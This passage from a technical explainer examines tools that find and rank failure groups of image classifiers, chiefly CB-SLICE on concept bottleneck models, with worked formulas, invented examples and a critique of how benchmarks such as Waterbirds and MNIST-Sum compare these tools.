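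How hard a failure is to repair depends on its cause. Some groups, such as distant or half-hidden pedestrians, are hard for every model, and collecting more pictures of them may not help much. In that case, their excess errors overstate how much a developer can gain from a repair. A repair can also lower accuracy on other groups, as the teddy-bear test in HiBug2 showed.

One repair can also fix several groups. In Waterbirds, reliance on the background causes the errors on both landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. If the network did as well on these groups as on the same kinds of bird in their usual surroundings, about 34 of the 83 held-out errors would disappear. If all four groups were equally common, about 93 of the 116 errors per 1,000 images would disappear. Ranking the two groups separately would underestimate the value of removing the shortcut, so it makes sense to add up the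 excess errors of groups with the same likely cause before dividing by the cost of the fix.

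## Grouping errors by concept and ranking the groups by coherence

Damage scores work only on groups that someone can describe, because a developer has to find all the images in a group before counting its errors. Konforti and colleagues therefore rank groups by how consistent they are. Their tool, CB-SLICE (ICML 2026), groups errors by the nameable concepts that the classifier predicted for each image.

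### Concept bottleneck models

CB-SLICE works only on concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts and then predict the label from those concepts alone. The idea is old, but *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave it its current form and name. One network, the concept predictor *g*, turns an image *x* into a list of probabilities ĉ = g(x), such as 0.9 for "black bill" and 0.2 for "webbed feet". A second, usually much smaller network, the label predictor *f*, turns that list into a label, ŷ = f(ĉ). Each training image needs a label and a yes-or-no value for every concept. Developers can train the two networks separately, train *f* on the outputs of a finished *g*, or train both together.

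This design lets a person change one predicted concept and see the effect on the label, which Koh and colleagues call an intervention. If a model grades a knee X-ray as severe arthritis, a radiologist can set "bone spur" to "no" and see the new grade. On such X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the model's typical error from over 0.4 grades to about 0.3. An intervention changes only the value inside the model, so it shows what the model relies on, not whether bone spurs cause arthritis.

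Here is an invented label predictor for Waterbirds with two concepts. Its score for "waterbird" is

s = −3 + 2.5 · (medium size) + 2 · (lake),

and the probability of "waterbird" is 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). Suppose a small landbird stands in front of a lake, and the concept predictor wrongly decides that it is of medium size. The score is 1.5, so the model is 82% sure that it sees a waterbird. Setting "medium size" to 0 lowers the score to −1 and the probability to 27%, so the label becomes correct.

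### Picking the concepts that sway the label

CB-SLICE starts with the held-out images that the model misclassified and looks for the concepts with the most influence on their labels. It borrows a formula from Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, who wanted to know which concepts an expert should check first. On bird photographs, they found that a single wrong concept raised the model's error by 25%, so the choice matters. The score of concept *i* on one image is

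Tᵢ = (1 − ĉᵢ) · KL(ŷ₀ ‖ ŷ) + ĉᵢ · KL(ŷ₁ ‖ ŷ).

Here ŷ is the model's original label probabilities, and ŷ₀ and ŷ₁ are the probabilities after setting the concept to 0 or 1. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is 0 when they are the same. The formula weights each possible change by the probability the model assigns to that concept value.

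Konforti and colleagues give the label predictor yes-or-no concepts instead of probabilities. Setting a concept to the value the model already chose then changes nothing, so one of the two terms is always 0. In the example, if the model is 70% sure of "medium size", switching that concept off gives a divergence of 0.72. This is weighted by the remaining 30%, so the score is 0.3 × 0.72 = 0.21. If the model is 99% sure of "lake", switching that off gives a divergence of 0.47, but the score is only 0.01 × 0.47 = 0.005.

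The formula therefore favours concepts that the model is unsure about. If the model had been 99% sure of the wrong size, the score for "medium size" would have dropped from 0.21 to 0.007, although the wrong size would still have caused the error. This weighting makes sense for Shin and colleagues, because an expert who has not yet looked at the image doesn't know which concepts are wrong. CB-SLICE already has the true concepts of its held-out images, so it could also count how many labels become correct when each wrong concept is corrected, though this count would miss errors in which every concept is correct.

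CB-SLICE averages the scores over the misclassified images of each class and keeps the ten highest-scoring concepts per class. Waterbirds has 112 concepts for parts of the bird and four for the background, and this filter leaves at most 20 of the 116. In a test on this dataset, the clusters matched the planted failure modes better with the filter than without it. A test dataset of digit pictures has only nine concepts, so the filter keeps them all.

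### Clustering the errors

The next step groups the misclassified images by their scores on the chosen concepts. CB-SLICE first converts each probability into a logit, log(ĉ / (1 − ĉ)), which is 0 for a probability of 0.5, about 2.2 for 0.9 and about 4.6 for 0.99. This spreads out the confident predictions, which would otherwise crowd together near 0 and 1. It then fits a mixture model, as Domino does, but to errors only and to concept logits instead of CLIP embeddings. The fit minimises

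−Σₓ log Σⱼ αⱼ N(h | μⱼ, Σⱼ) + λ (L_true + L_pred).

In the first part, *h* is the list of logits for image *x*, αⱼ is the share of images in cluster *j*, and N is a Gaussian distribution with mean μⱼ and covariance Σⱼ. This part is small when every image lies close to the centre of some cluster. The other two terms come from two simple classifiers that receive only an image's probabilities of belonging to each cluster. One predicts the image's true concepts, and the other predicts the concepts that the model assigned. Their errors are L_true and L_pred, and λ, which ranged from 5 to 40 in the experiments, sets the weight of these errors.

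The term for true concepts is needed because the logits reflect only what the model predicted. If the model mistakes a handwritten 3 for a 2, its logits look like those of a real 2, and clustering on logits alone could put the two images together. The classifier that predicts the true digit from the cluster can tell them apart only if they are in different clusters. In a test on pictures of digits, the version with both extra terms gave the best clusters. A mixture model did better than a simple linear layer by up to ten points, but only on the accuracy of the two extra classifiers, which is part of the training objective.

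The user sets the number of clusters, and Konforti and colleagues used between 7 and 16. They suggest raising it until the training loss stops falling, which requires no knowledge of the true failure modes. On the digit pictures, the loss and the match with the planted failure modes both levelled off at between five and ten clusters. They checked this only on that dataset, where they used 15 clusters for one of their two models.

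### Naming a cluster

To describe a cluster, CB-SLICE applies the same kind of formula to cluster membership. For each concept and each image in the cluster, it calculates

Aᵢ = (1 − ĉᵢ) · KL(P₀ ‖ P) + ĉᵢ · KL(P₁ ‖ P),

where P gives the image's probability of belonging to the cluster, and P₀ and P₁ are its values after the concept is set to 0 or 1. The concepts with the highest averages become the cluster's keywords, of which the paper shows five. Each keyword also records whether the model thinks the concept is present and whether it is right. "Medium size (wrong)" tells a developer more than "medium size" from a captioning model would.

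These keywords are the concepts that make the images in a cluster similar, but they may not be the concepts that made the label wrong. Only the filter in the first step connects the keywords to the label, and it has no effect when a dataset has few concepts. One could test the connection directly by correcting the keywords on every image in a cluster and counting how many labels become right. Konforti and colleagues judge the explanations by examples and don't report such a count.

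### Misread concepts and rare combinations

The clearest examples come from MNIST-Sum, a dataset that Konforti and colleagues made from handwritten digits. Each picture shows two digits from 0 to 3 side by side, and the label is their sum. The concepts are the value of the left digit, the value of the right digit and whether the digits are red. Most pairs have 250 training pictures. The researchers planted two failure modes by including only 25 pictures of (2, 2) and making 225 of the 250 pictures of (1, 1) red.

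The table lists four of the clusters the paper describes. The last column is calculated for the whole group from the accuracies of the model whose two networks were trained together.

| Digits | Digits the model read | Sum it gave | Accuracy on all such pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 3 and 2 | 5 | 95.2% |
| 0 and 2 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 97.2% |
| 1 and 1, not red | 1 and 1, not red | wrong | 0% |
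| 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 | 5 | 0% |

In the first two rows, the concept predictor misread a digit, and the label predictor correctly added the digits it received, including the wrong one. The keywords for the first cluster included both "2 on the right" and "no 3 on the right", so the model was not uncertain between the two. A developer could add training pictures of 3s that resemble 2s.

In the last two rows, the concept predictor read both digits correctly, but the label predictor still got the sum wrong. Each digit is common on its own, but the label predictor had seen the combination only 25 times. The natural fix would be to add more pictures of these pairs and retrain only the small label predictor. The keywords distinguish the two kinds of fault, which Domino's phrases can't do. The same pattern appeared when the model had to tell men from women in celebrity portraits. Blond men without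 a big nose made up about 1.5% of the data, compared with about 22% for women with the same features, and the model mislabelled such men even though it had recognised their hair and nose correctly.

The two kinds also differ in the accuracies in the table. A sum of 6 is possible only for the pair (3, 3), and the model got about 238 of the 250 held-out pictures of that pair right. That is about 1.5 points below its overall accuracy of roughly 96.7%, and its accuracy on all pictures with a 3 on the right is slightly above the overall figure. Konforti and colleagues present the misread 3 as a previously unknown failure mode, but it isn't one by the ten-point margin that Eyuboglu and colleagues used. Some particular way of writing a 3 may well be a failure mode, but the concept list has no word for it. The keyword names the mistake, so a developer can't use it to find new pictures that the model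 would misread.

### What a wrong concept can hide

On Waterbirds, CB-SLICE found a cluster of landbirds that the model mistook for waterbirds because it wrongly predicted that they were medium-sized. About 94% of the images labelled "medium size" show waterbirds, as do nearly all of those with a lake in the background. Konforti and colleagues note that the model classifies about 80% of landbirds on water correctly, so the background alone can't explain the errors. They conclude that the wrong size combined with the water background is the more precise cause.

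The wrong size prediction may come from the water in the background, however. In training, most medium-sized birds are waterbirds and 95% of waterbirds are on water, so a concept predictor could learn to treat a lake as evidence of size. Koh and colleagues gave each bird species its own kind of background in training and swapped the backgrounds at test time. Their bottleneck models got about 7% of the concepts wrong, compared with about 3% on ordinary photographs. They mislabelled 48% to 50% of the birds, while a standard network mislabelled 63%, so a bottleneck reduces the influence of the background without removing it.

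Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found a related problem by covering parts of bird photographs (*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, 2024). Covering the part that a concept refers to changed the concept's predicted probability by 0.113 on average, and covering an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. A model could still predict the colour of a covered tail, apparently from the head and body. These tests concern concepts tied to one part of the bird, unlike size. To test size, a developer could paste the same landbird onto land and onto water and compare the size predictions, which is easy with a dataset made by pasting birds onto backgrounds.

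The concept labels that CB-SLICE treats as correct can also be wrong. In the bird data, Koh and colleagues replaced the annotators' noisy answers with a majority vote for each species, and Konforti and colleagues did the same. If most birds of a species have a black bill, every bird of that species is labeled as having one, including a young bird whose bill is brown. When the model correctly predicts "no black bill" for that bird, CB-SLICE counts the prediction as a mistake.

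Errors in the concept labels also damage the model. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) flipped randomly chosen labels in the bird data before training. With 10% flipped, accuracy on 200 species fell by 16.6 points, and with 40% flipped it fell from 74.3% to 4.0%. Correcting every concept by hand after training raised the 40% model's accuracy to only 53.1%, because its label predictor had also learned from the wrong concepts. Real annotators make fewer and less random mistakes, but few developers have clean labels for a hundred concepts. For MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs, Konforti and colleagues had CLIP assign the labels, so CB-SLICE depended on an outside model there, although they criticise other tools for relying on outside models in their explanations.

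CB-SLICE has a more basic limit because it explains the bottleneck model, which may not be the model the developer wants to repair. The ordinary network was 75.0% accurate on waterbirds on land, while the two bottleneck models were 63.6% and 47.7% accurate. A bottleneck model can also lack a shortcut that the ordinary network has. If the MNIST-Sum concept list left out "red", the label predictor would have no direct way to learn that red means a sum of 2, but an ordinary network could still learn it. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* proposes to narrow this gap by taking the concepts from a sparse autoencoder trained on the original network, then having a multimodal language model name them. It also notes that earlier bottleneck models often perform much worse than ordinary networks once researchers prevent the concept scores from carrying extra information.

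### The ranking score

CB-SLICE gives each cluster a score between 0 and 1, which Konforti and colleagues call slice informativeness:

SI = ρ · ½ · (MC + (1 + SC) / 2)

MC measures how much the wrong predictions in a cluster agree. It is 1 − H / log L, where L is the number of classes, H = −Σ pₗ log pₗ is the entropy of the predictions, and pₗ is the share of the cluster's images that the model labelled *l*. MC is 1 if the model gave every image the same wrong label, and 0 if it spread its predictions evenly over all the classes.

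SC measures how tight the cluster is. It is the average cosine similarity between the images' logits and the cluster's centre. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

The factor ρ = 1 − e^(−N/τ) penalises small clusters. N is the number of images in the cluster, with each image weighted by its probability of belonging there, and τ sets how many images a cluster needs before the penalty fades. ρ is 0.63 when N equals τ and 0.95 when N is three times τ.

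Two invented clusters from a two-class task show how the score would work without the penalty. The first is tight, with 5 images that all have the same wrong label and a cosine similarity of 0.9, so it would score ½ × (1 + 0.95) = 0.975. The second is looser, with 40 images and a cosine similarity of 0.3. Of those images, 36 have one wrong label and 4 have the other, which gives an agreement of 0.53 and a score of ½ × (0.53 + 0.65) = 0.59.

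| τ | Tight cluster (5 images) | Loose cluster (40 images) | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.59 | Tight |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.59 | Tight |
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.58 | Loose |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.51 | Loose |

The order changes at τ ≈ 5.4. Konforti and colleagues list the number of clusters and the λ they chose for each dataset, but they give no value for τ. The choice of τ matters for clusters of the size they had. The accuracies of their jointly trained model on Waterbirds imply about 95 errors, which they divided into ten clusters, so the average cluster had nine or ten images. For a cluster of that size, ρ is about 0.85 with τ = 5 and about 0.38 with τ = 20.

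The order also depends on how many images the developer has. Doubling the held-out set would double both clusters, to about 10 and 80 images, which has the same effect as halving τ. With τ = 10, the loose cluster would no longer rank first, although the model and its weaknesses had not changed. Setting τ as a share of the errors instead of a number of images would avoid this.

The tightness term may be worse at telling coherent groups from mixed ones than it seems. Cosine similarity compares directions from the point where every logit is 0, meaning a 50% chance for each concept. Most concepts are absent from most images, so very different errors can share many strongly negative logits. Suppose two images have equally confident predictions for 20 concepts and disagree on four, which is more than enough to separate a gull from a woodpecker. Their cosine similarity is still 0.6, which counts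 as 0.8 in the score.

### What the score leaves out

Only misclassified images are clustered, so the coherence score can't distinguish a group on which the model nearly always fails from one on which it rarely does. Landbirds on water are a real failure mode, though the model classifies four in five of them correctly. A tight cluster of the ones it gets wrong would have the same score if the model classified 999 in 1,000 correctly.

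The agreement term also adds very little in a task with two classes. A misclassified waterbird can only be predicted as a landbird, and vice versa, so agreement measures only whether the cluster mixes the two true classes. A cluster of all the misclassified waterbirds would get a perfect 1, even if some were on land and others on water. Three of the four datasets that Konforti and colleagues used have two classes.

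Agreement on a wrong label is more informative when there are more classes, but images can share a wrong label for unrelated reasons. On MNIST-Sum, the model predicted a sum of 5 for some pictures of (3, 3) because it misread a digit, and for pictures of (2, 2) because that pair was rare. A cluster containing both kinds of error would have perfect agreement but need two different fixes.

Suppose that CB-SLICE put the Waterbirds errors of the jointly trained model into four clusters, one for each combination of bird and background, all equally tight, with a cosine similarity of 0.6. The table uses τ = 10. Excess errors are the errors beyond the number expected from the average error rate of the bird's class.

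| Cluster | Errors | Accuracy on the whole group | SI | Excess errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 41 of 775 | 94.7% | 0.89 | −13 |
| Landbirds on water | 30 of 155 | 80.6% | 0.86 | 28 |
| Waterbirds on land | 16 of 44 | 63.6% | 0.72 | 13 |
| Landbirds on land | 8 of 2,722 | 99.7% | 0.50 | −28 |

When agreement and tightness are equal, the score orders clusters by their number of errors, at any value of τ. Waterbirds on water come first, although the model does better on them than on waterbirds as a whole. In a real run the clusters would differ in tightness, and the two real failure modes would not necessarily be the tighter ones.

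Konforti and colleagues don't test whether the top-ranked clusters are the planted failure modes. They use the score to choose which clusters to show as examples, and some of these match a planted failure mode while others match none. They also use it to compare versions of their tool. Adding the concept filter and the extra clustering terms raised both the score and the match with the planted failure modes. This is some evidence that the score measures something useful, but it compares whole runs, not clusters within a run. The filter also reduces the number of concepts over which the score measures tightness, so scores with and without it aren't on the same scale.

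CB-SLICE found planted failure modes more precisely than most of its rivals, but precision at 10 scores the best-matching cluster regardless of its rank, so it doesn't test the ranking. One could test the ranking by comparing the precision of the top one or two clusters from each run with that of randomly picked clusters, as Varma and colleagues did for RaVL. On Waterbirds, random picks would already do fairly well, because 46 of the roughly 95 errors belong to the two planted failure modes.

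Results on other tools give little reason to expect that a group's coherence predicts whether it reflects a real weakness. When people described clusters from Domino and PlaneSpot, the number of images that fitted a description did not predict whether it named a real weakness. Those tools don't group images by the model's own concepts, so the finding may not apply to CB-SLICE.

### The case for coherence

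The main argument for looking at coherence first is that the errors in some clusters have no common theme. A mixture model assigns every error to a cluster, including images that are blurry, mislabeled or misclassified by chance. Such a leftover cluster can be large, and a ranking by number of errors could put it at the top even though a developer would learn nothing from it. Its images would probably differ in their concepts, so a low tightness score would move it down the list.

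The other argument is that named problems are easier to fix. The best evidence is Enouen and Galhotra's *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining* (2025). They showed six people the concepts that bottleneck models had learned and asked them to mark those that shouldn't matter, such as "beach" or "forest" when classifying a bird. Their tool, CBDebug, then retrains the model so that the marked concepts no longer help to predict the label.

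It does this mainly by changing how much each training image counts. It shuffles the labels among the images, which breaks any link between concept and label, and trains a small classifier to tell real pairs of concept and label from shuffled ones. Each image's weight is

u = η / (1 − η),

where η is the probability that this classifier assigns to "shuffled". If the classifier were perfect, the weight would be the number of such pairs expected by chance, divided by the number in the data. In the Waterbirds training set, chance alone would produce about 825 waterbirds on land, and there are 56, so each would get a weight of about 14.7. Each waterbird on water would get about 0.27. CBDebug also blends pictures of the marked concepts into some of the images with low weights, for instance by adding bamboo to a waterbird on water.

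The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for two kinds of bottleneck model. PIP-Net uses small image patches as concepts, and the post-hoc model uses phrases that CLIP matches to the image.

| Treatment | PIP-Net | Post-hoc model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 25.8% |
| Remove the marked concepts | 74.4% | 13.9% |
| Remove them and retrain as usual | 72.5% | 33.2% |
| CBDebug | 79.4% | 51.9% |

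Removing the concepts made the post-hoc model worse, probably because it had only 10 to 30 concepts and had relied little on the useful ones. Ordinary retraining brought the background back through other concepts, such as "water" and "bamboo". CBDebug improved the post-hoc model by 26 points, but its results had a standard deviation of 16 points across runs. Changing the weights alone did about as well on that model.

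So a name helps a lot once someone has a method that can use it. The experiment provides less evidence about ranking. Participants chose from a list of concepts and saw no clusters of errors, so the results don't show that the tightest cluster is the easiest to repair. Konforti and colleagues leave repair to future work.

Ranking by coherence is also biased towards problems that involve concepts already on the list, because clusters are tighter when the list describes them well. The errors from a serious failure on an attribute missing from the list, such as a chest drain, would probably be spread over several clusters or end up in the leftover one.

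### Coherence as a filter, damage for the order

It makes sense to use coherence to decide which clusters are worth looking at, then damage to decide which to look at first. Combining the two in any weighted sum would bring back the problem with SliceLine's α, where small changes in the weight reorder the list.

1. Set a minimum number of images, and drop smaller clusters. This replaces ρ and τ with a rule that anyone can check.
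2. Drop clusters whose keywords don't fit most of their images. In tasks with many classes, also look at whether the wrong labels agree.
3. Turn the keywords of each remaining cluster into a description of a group, and collect all the held-out images that fit it, including those that the model gets right.
4. Calculate the excess errors or expected cost of each group, and discard groups on which the model does no worse than on comparable images.
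5. Order the rest by that figure, and work down the list.

If the four clusters in the Waterbirds table above all passed the filter, the fourth step would remove waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. Landbirds on water would rank first, with 28 excess errors, and waterbirds on land second, with 13.

The third step is harder for CB-SLICE than for tools that start from tags, because some of its keywords are wrong predictions. A developer can't photograph "landbirds that the model takes for medium-sized", so they have to use the true concepts of the images in the cluster to restate the group as something like "small landbirds in front of a lake". Rare combinations are the easiest clusters to check, because all their keywords are correct and the developer can use the concept labels of the held-out set to find the whole group at once.

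No experiment has established how strict the filter should be. Comparing a cluster with random sets of errors of the same size would be too lenient, because the algorithm builds clusters to be tight. A better test is to split the errors in half, cluster each half and keep the clusters whose keywords appear in both. With only 95 errors, each half would have fewer than 50, so this test could miss rare failure modes.

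The errors in the rejected clusters are still worth counting. If they cause a small share of the total harm, the developer can ignore them for now. If they cause half of it, the concept list probably lacks an important attribute, and looking through those images by hand to find it will likely help more than fixing the top-ranked group.

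## Testing the tools on known spurious correlations

Coherence and damage scores don't measure how many failure modes a tool missed. To measure that, researchers need a model whose failure modes they already know, so they usually cause the failures themselves. They build a flaw into a dataset, train a classifier on it, and confirm that the classifier does badly where the flaw should cause errors. Then they run the tool without the labels that mark the flaw and check whether any cluster matches it.

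### Domino's 1,235 settings

Early papers tested their tools on a handful of datasets or relied on the researchers' own impressions of the clusters. For their 2022 paper on Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues generated 1,235 test cases, which they call settings. Each has a labelled dataset, a classifier trained on it and at least one known failure mode. The data are photographs (celebrity portraits and ImageNet), chest X-rays and EEG recordings of brain activity.

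| Cause of the failure | How they created it | Photographs | X-rays | EEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare subgroup | Cut a subclass to between 1% and 10% of its class | 177 | 15 | 10 |
| Spurious correlation | Drop images until an attribute and the label have a correlation of 0.2 to 0.8 | 520 | 176 | 10 |
| Wrong labels | Give 1% to 30% of a subclass the wrong label | 287 | 30 | 10 |

Suppose the benchmark calls for 1,000 portraits in which half the people smile, half wear glasses, and the two attributes have a correlation of 0.6. If smiles and glasses were unrelated, 250 portraits would show both. The correlation adds 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 150 more, where 0.5 is the standard deviation of each yes-or-no attribute. The selected set therefore has 400 portraits with both, 400 with neither, 100 with only a smile and 100 with only glasses. The paper's appendix gives the standard deviation as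 μ(1 − μ), which is the variance. If the code contains the same slip, the correlation in this example would be only 0.15. By the same measure, the correlation in the Waterbirds training set is 0.87, stronger than any that the benchmark targets.

A classifier doesn't always learn the planted flaw, so Eyuboglu and colleagues kept a setting only if the classifier's accuracy was at least 10 points lower on the planted subgroup than on the other images.

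A trained classifier can have failure modes other than the planted ones, so the tests also used simulated classifiers, whose predictions are drawn at random. On photographs, a simulated classifier is right 40% of the time inside the planted subgroup and 75% of the time outside it. Its errors outside the subgroup are random, so it should not do badly on any other group that someone could describe. These simulations are less realistic, because a real network's mistakes depend on what the picture shows. Their 35-point gap is much larger than the 10-point minimum for trained classifiers, which helps to explain why the tools often scored higher on simulated classifiers.

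Domino found 36% of the known failure modes, while earlier tools found at most 23% to 24%. Its advantage was largest for rare subgroups and wrong labels. When Eyuboglu and colleagues gave every tool the same CLIP embeddings, Domino's mean precision at 10 on these two kinds of failure in photographs was 0.639, about twice that of GEORGE, the next best.

Domino was weak at finding spurious correlations. On photographs, it did worse than a baseline that simply sorts the images by the confusion matrix. The baseline also did well on the X-rays and the EEG recordings. Correlations make up more than half of the benchmark, so a new tool for finding them should at least beat this baseline.

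### Precision at 10 and matched group frequency

To calculate precision at 10, researchers take each known failure mode in turn and look at the ten most typical images of every cluster. They record the highest share of those ten that belongs to the failure mode, then average over the *m* failure modes:

P@10 = (1/m) Σᵢ maxⱼ (images of failure mode *i* among the top ten of cluster *j*) / 10.

Konforti and colleagues add matched group frequency (MGF), which is the share of all images in a failure mode's best-matching cluster that belong to that failure mode.

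Suppose a tool returns three clusters on Waterbirds. Each cell gives the count among the top ten images, then the count in the whole cluster.

| Cluster | Images | Waterbirds on land | Landbirds on water |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 8, 12 | 0, 4 |
| B | 50 | 1, 3 | 6, 20 |
| C | 20 | 0, 1 | 5, 14 |

Cluster A best matches waterbirds on land, with 8 of its top ten images, and cluster B best matches landbirds on water, with 6 of its top ten. Precision at 10 is therefore (0.8 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.70. MGF uses the same two clusters and is (12/40 + 20/50) / 2 = 0.35. Cluster C is much purer than B, since 14 of its 20 images are landbirds on water, but neither score includes it because one fewer of its top ten images matched.

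Neither score measures how much of a failure mode the tool has found. Cluster B contains only 20 of the 155 held-out landbirds on water, and a cluster with ten of them and nothing else would get a perfect result on both. Konforti and colleagues defend this choice, arguing that a small, pure cluster may reveal a distinct problem within a broad group, such as young men among blond men, and that a score for completeness would favor tools that hide it.

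### Datasets with known answers

Later papers mostly test on a few ready-made datasets, most commonly Waterbirds. In CelebA, which has 40 labelled attributes, researchers choose a label and an attribute that are correlated, usually blond hair and being a woman. In MetaShift's training set, 745 of the 895 cat photographs were taken indoors and 745 of the 895 dog photographs were taken outdoors, so the expected failure modes are outdoor cats and indoor dogs. In NICO++, researchers set how strongly each object is correlated with one kind of surroundings, commonly at 75%, 90% or 95%.

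SpotCheck, which Plumb and colleagues introduced alongside their tool PlaneSpot, uses synthetic pictures instead. The network's task is to detect whether a picture contains a square. The pictures vary in a few features, such as background, object colour and which other objects appear. For each test, the software picks a random set of weaknesses, each defined by particular feature values, and the researchers train a network to have them.

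Because they control every feature, they can count false alarms as well as hits. The discovery rate is the share of planted weaknesses that a tool finds, and the false discovery rate is the share of its clusters that match none of them. Tools struggled when a network had several weaknesses, and PlaneSpot did best on both measures. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) later used SpotCheck to test a tool that groups images by which training examples influenced the model's predictions. But success on simple shapes doesn't always carry over to photographs, as the reversal between Spotlight and Domino showed.

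GESD, released in 2025 with the tool *GH-ESD*, covers models that locate or outline objects. Three senior researchers studied the mistakes of four object detectors and one segmentation model on about 12,000 images. They wrote 42 descriptions of recurring failures, half of them for detection, such as a dumpster that looks like a truck. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours matching individual objects to the descriptions. Finally, the researchers replaced the models' predictions with the correct answers on every object outside the known failure modes.

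That last step makes the scores easier to interpret, because no unlabelled failure mode remains. It also makes the search easier than in practice, because there are no stray errors to mislead a tool. On the detection half, GH-ESD had a precision at 10 of 0.73, HiBug2 0.63, HiBug 0.31 and FACTS 0.28. The FACTS score is weak evidence of how well it works, because it was built for whole images and the researchers had to count an entire image as an error if a single box in it was wrong.

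On each of these benchmarks, the tool built by the benchmark's own makers performed best overall. This doesn't make the results wrong, but people who build a tool and a benchmark together are likely to have the same kinds of failure in mind for both.

### The CB-SLICE comparison

In 2026, Konforti and colleagues compared CB-SLICE with five other methods on Waterbirds, CelebA, MetaShift and their own MNIST-Sum. CB-SLICE needs a concept bottleneck model, so the table shows the results for these models, with their two networks trained together. Each cell gives precision at 10, then MGF, both averaged over five runs.

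| Dataset | CB-SLICE | Domino | HiBug2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.83, 0.76 | 0.62, 0.24 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| CelebA | 0.84, 0.66 | 0.64, 0.53 | 0.40, 0.39 |
| MetaShift | 0.91, 0.86 | 0.86, 0.40 | 0.50, 0.44 |
| MNIST-Sum | 1.00, 0.95 | 0.41, 0.02 | 0.50, 0.56 |

GEORGE came close on MetaShift (0.84 and 0.72) but did badly on Waterbirds (0.18 and 0.08). Spotlight and k-means, a standard clustering algorithm that ignores errors, never exceeded 0.15 precision at 10 on these models.

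CB-SLICE's lead in precision at 10 is less consistent than the table suggests. When Konforti and colleagues trained the two networks one after the other, CB-SLICE scored 0.78 on Waterbirds against Domino's 0.72, and it was level with GEORGE on MetaShift. Its lead in MGF held up better, at 0.70 against 0.17 on Waterbirds. That lead over the other methods also stayed large when the researchers replaced the image network with DenseNet-121.

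### Whether the comparison is fair

CB-SLICE had an advantage over Domino, GEORGE and Spotlight because it uses the true concepts to form its clusters, while they don't use them at all. For Waterbirds, these concepts include the backgrounds, which, together with the type of bird, define the known failure modes. The other datasets are similar, with "blond hair" on the concept list for CelebA, "indoor" and "outdoor" for MetaShift, and the digits and the colour red for MNIST-Sum. A developer who had the concept labels for Waterbirds wouldn't need a tool to find its failures. A more informative test would remove the background concepts and check whether CB-SLICE still finds the failures.

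HiBug2 received the true concept labels, but Konforti and colleagues changed how it searches. It normally searches one class at a time, which gave groups too small for a meaningful precision at 10, so they had it search all the images together. Its combinations of concepts then couldn't include the class, although the known failure modes depend on it. Of the 930 held-out pictures with water behind the bird, 155 (17%) show landbirds, and of the 2,766 with land behind the bird, 44 (1.6%) show waterbirds. HiBug2 could exceed these rates only by finding features of the birds that stand in for the class.

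HiBug2's score on MNIST-Sum suggests another restriction. The failure modes there are the pair (2, 2) and the pair (1, 1) when it isn't red. Combinations of two and three concepts describe these exactly, so a full search should score 1.0. On an ordinary network, HiBug2 scored 0.55 on both measures. It would get this score by finding (2, 2) exactly and describing the other group only as (1, 1). Only 25 in 250 of the (1, 1) pairs are not red, so the average would be (1.0 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.55. The adapted search may therefore have considered only concepts that are present, though the original HiBug2 can also search for absent ones.

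CB-SLICE also clusters only errors, which makes the known failure modes much easier to isolate. Landbirds on water account for about 32% of the jointly trained Waterbirds model's errors and waterbirds on land for 17%, but they make up only 4% and 1% of the held-out images. Domino clusters correct predictions too, which limits its MGF. If a cluster contained a quarter of the held-out set, landbirds on water would make up only 17% of it even if all 155 were included.

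The confusion matrix already sorts errors by true class, which gives a baseline for the tools. If one cluster held all the misclassified landbirds and another all the misclassified waterbirds, about 79% of the landbirds would be on water and 28% of the waterbirds on land, for an MGF of 0.53. The table compares this baseline, calculated from the accuracies in the CB-SLICE paper, with the tools' MGF. For MNIST-Sum, the baseline sorts the errors by their true sum.

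| Dataset | Errors sorted by true class | Domino | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| MetaShift | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| MNIST-Sum | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.95 |

Sorting the errors by class beats Domino on all three datasets and matches GEORGE on MetaShift, and it uses no embeddings or concept labels. CB-SLICE improves on this baseline by 0.14 to 0.28, which is a real gain but much smaller than its gain over Domino. Konforti and colleagues don't include the baseline, although Eyuboglu and colleagues had shown in 2022 that it was hard to beat on correlations.

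CelebA is harder for the baseline because only about 18% of the misclassified men are blond, so sorting by class would leave that failure mode mixed in with other errors. The other CelebA target is unclear. The paper names women with heavy makeup as a failure mode but reports accuracy by lipstick, and accuracy is higher for women wearing lipstick (98.2%) than for those without (70.7%). Since lipstick and heavy makeup usually go together, the intended failure mode was probably women without makeup.

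Having more clusters can also raise a tool's score, because precision at 10 uses the best match for each failure mode. On the jointly trained Waterbirds model, CB-SLICE had ten clusters and Domino four. Konforti and colleagues chose Domino's number with the silhouette score, which measures how well separated clusters are without accounting for errors, instead of using Domino's default of 25. If tools returned random sets of ten images, their expected precision at 10 would vary with the number of sets roughly as follows.

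| Random sets drawn from | 4 sets | 10 sets |
|---|---|---|
| All held-out images | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Errors only | 0.38 | 0.46 |

Ten random sets of errors would thus score 0.46, more than HiBug2 or GEORGE did on this model. CB-SLICE scored 0.83, far above that, so its concepts clearly help. But a fair comparison would give every tool the same images and the same number of clusters, and would also report the score for random sets.

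### Why papers disagree about the same tool

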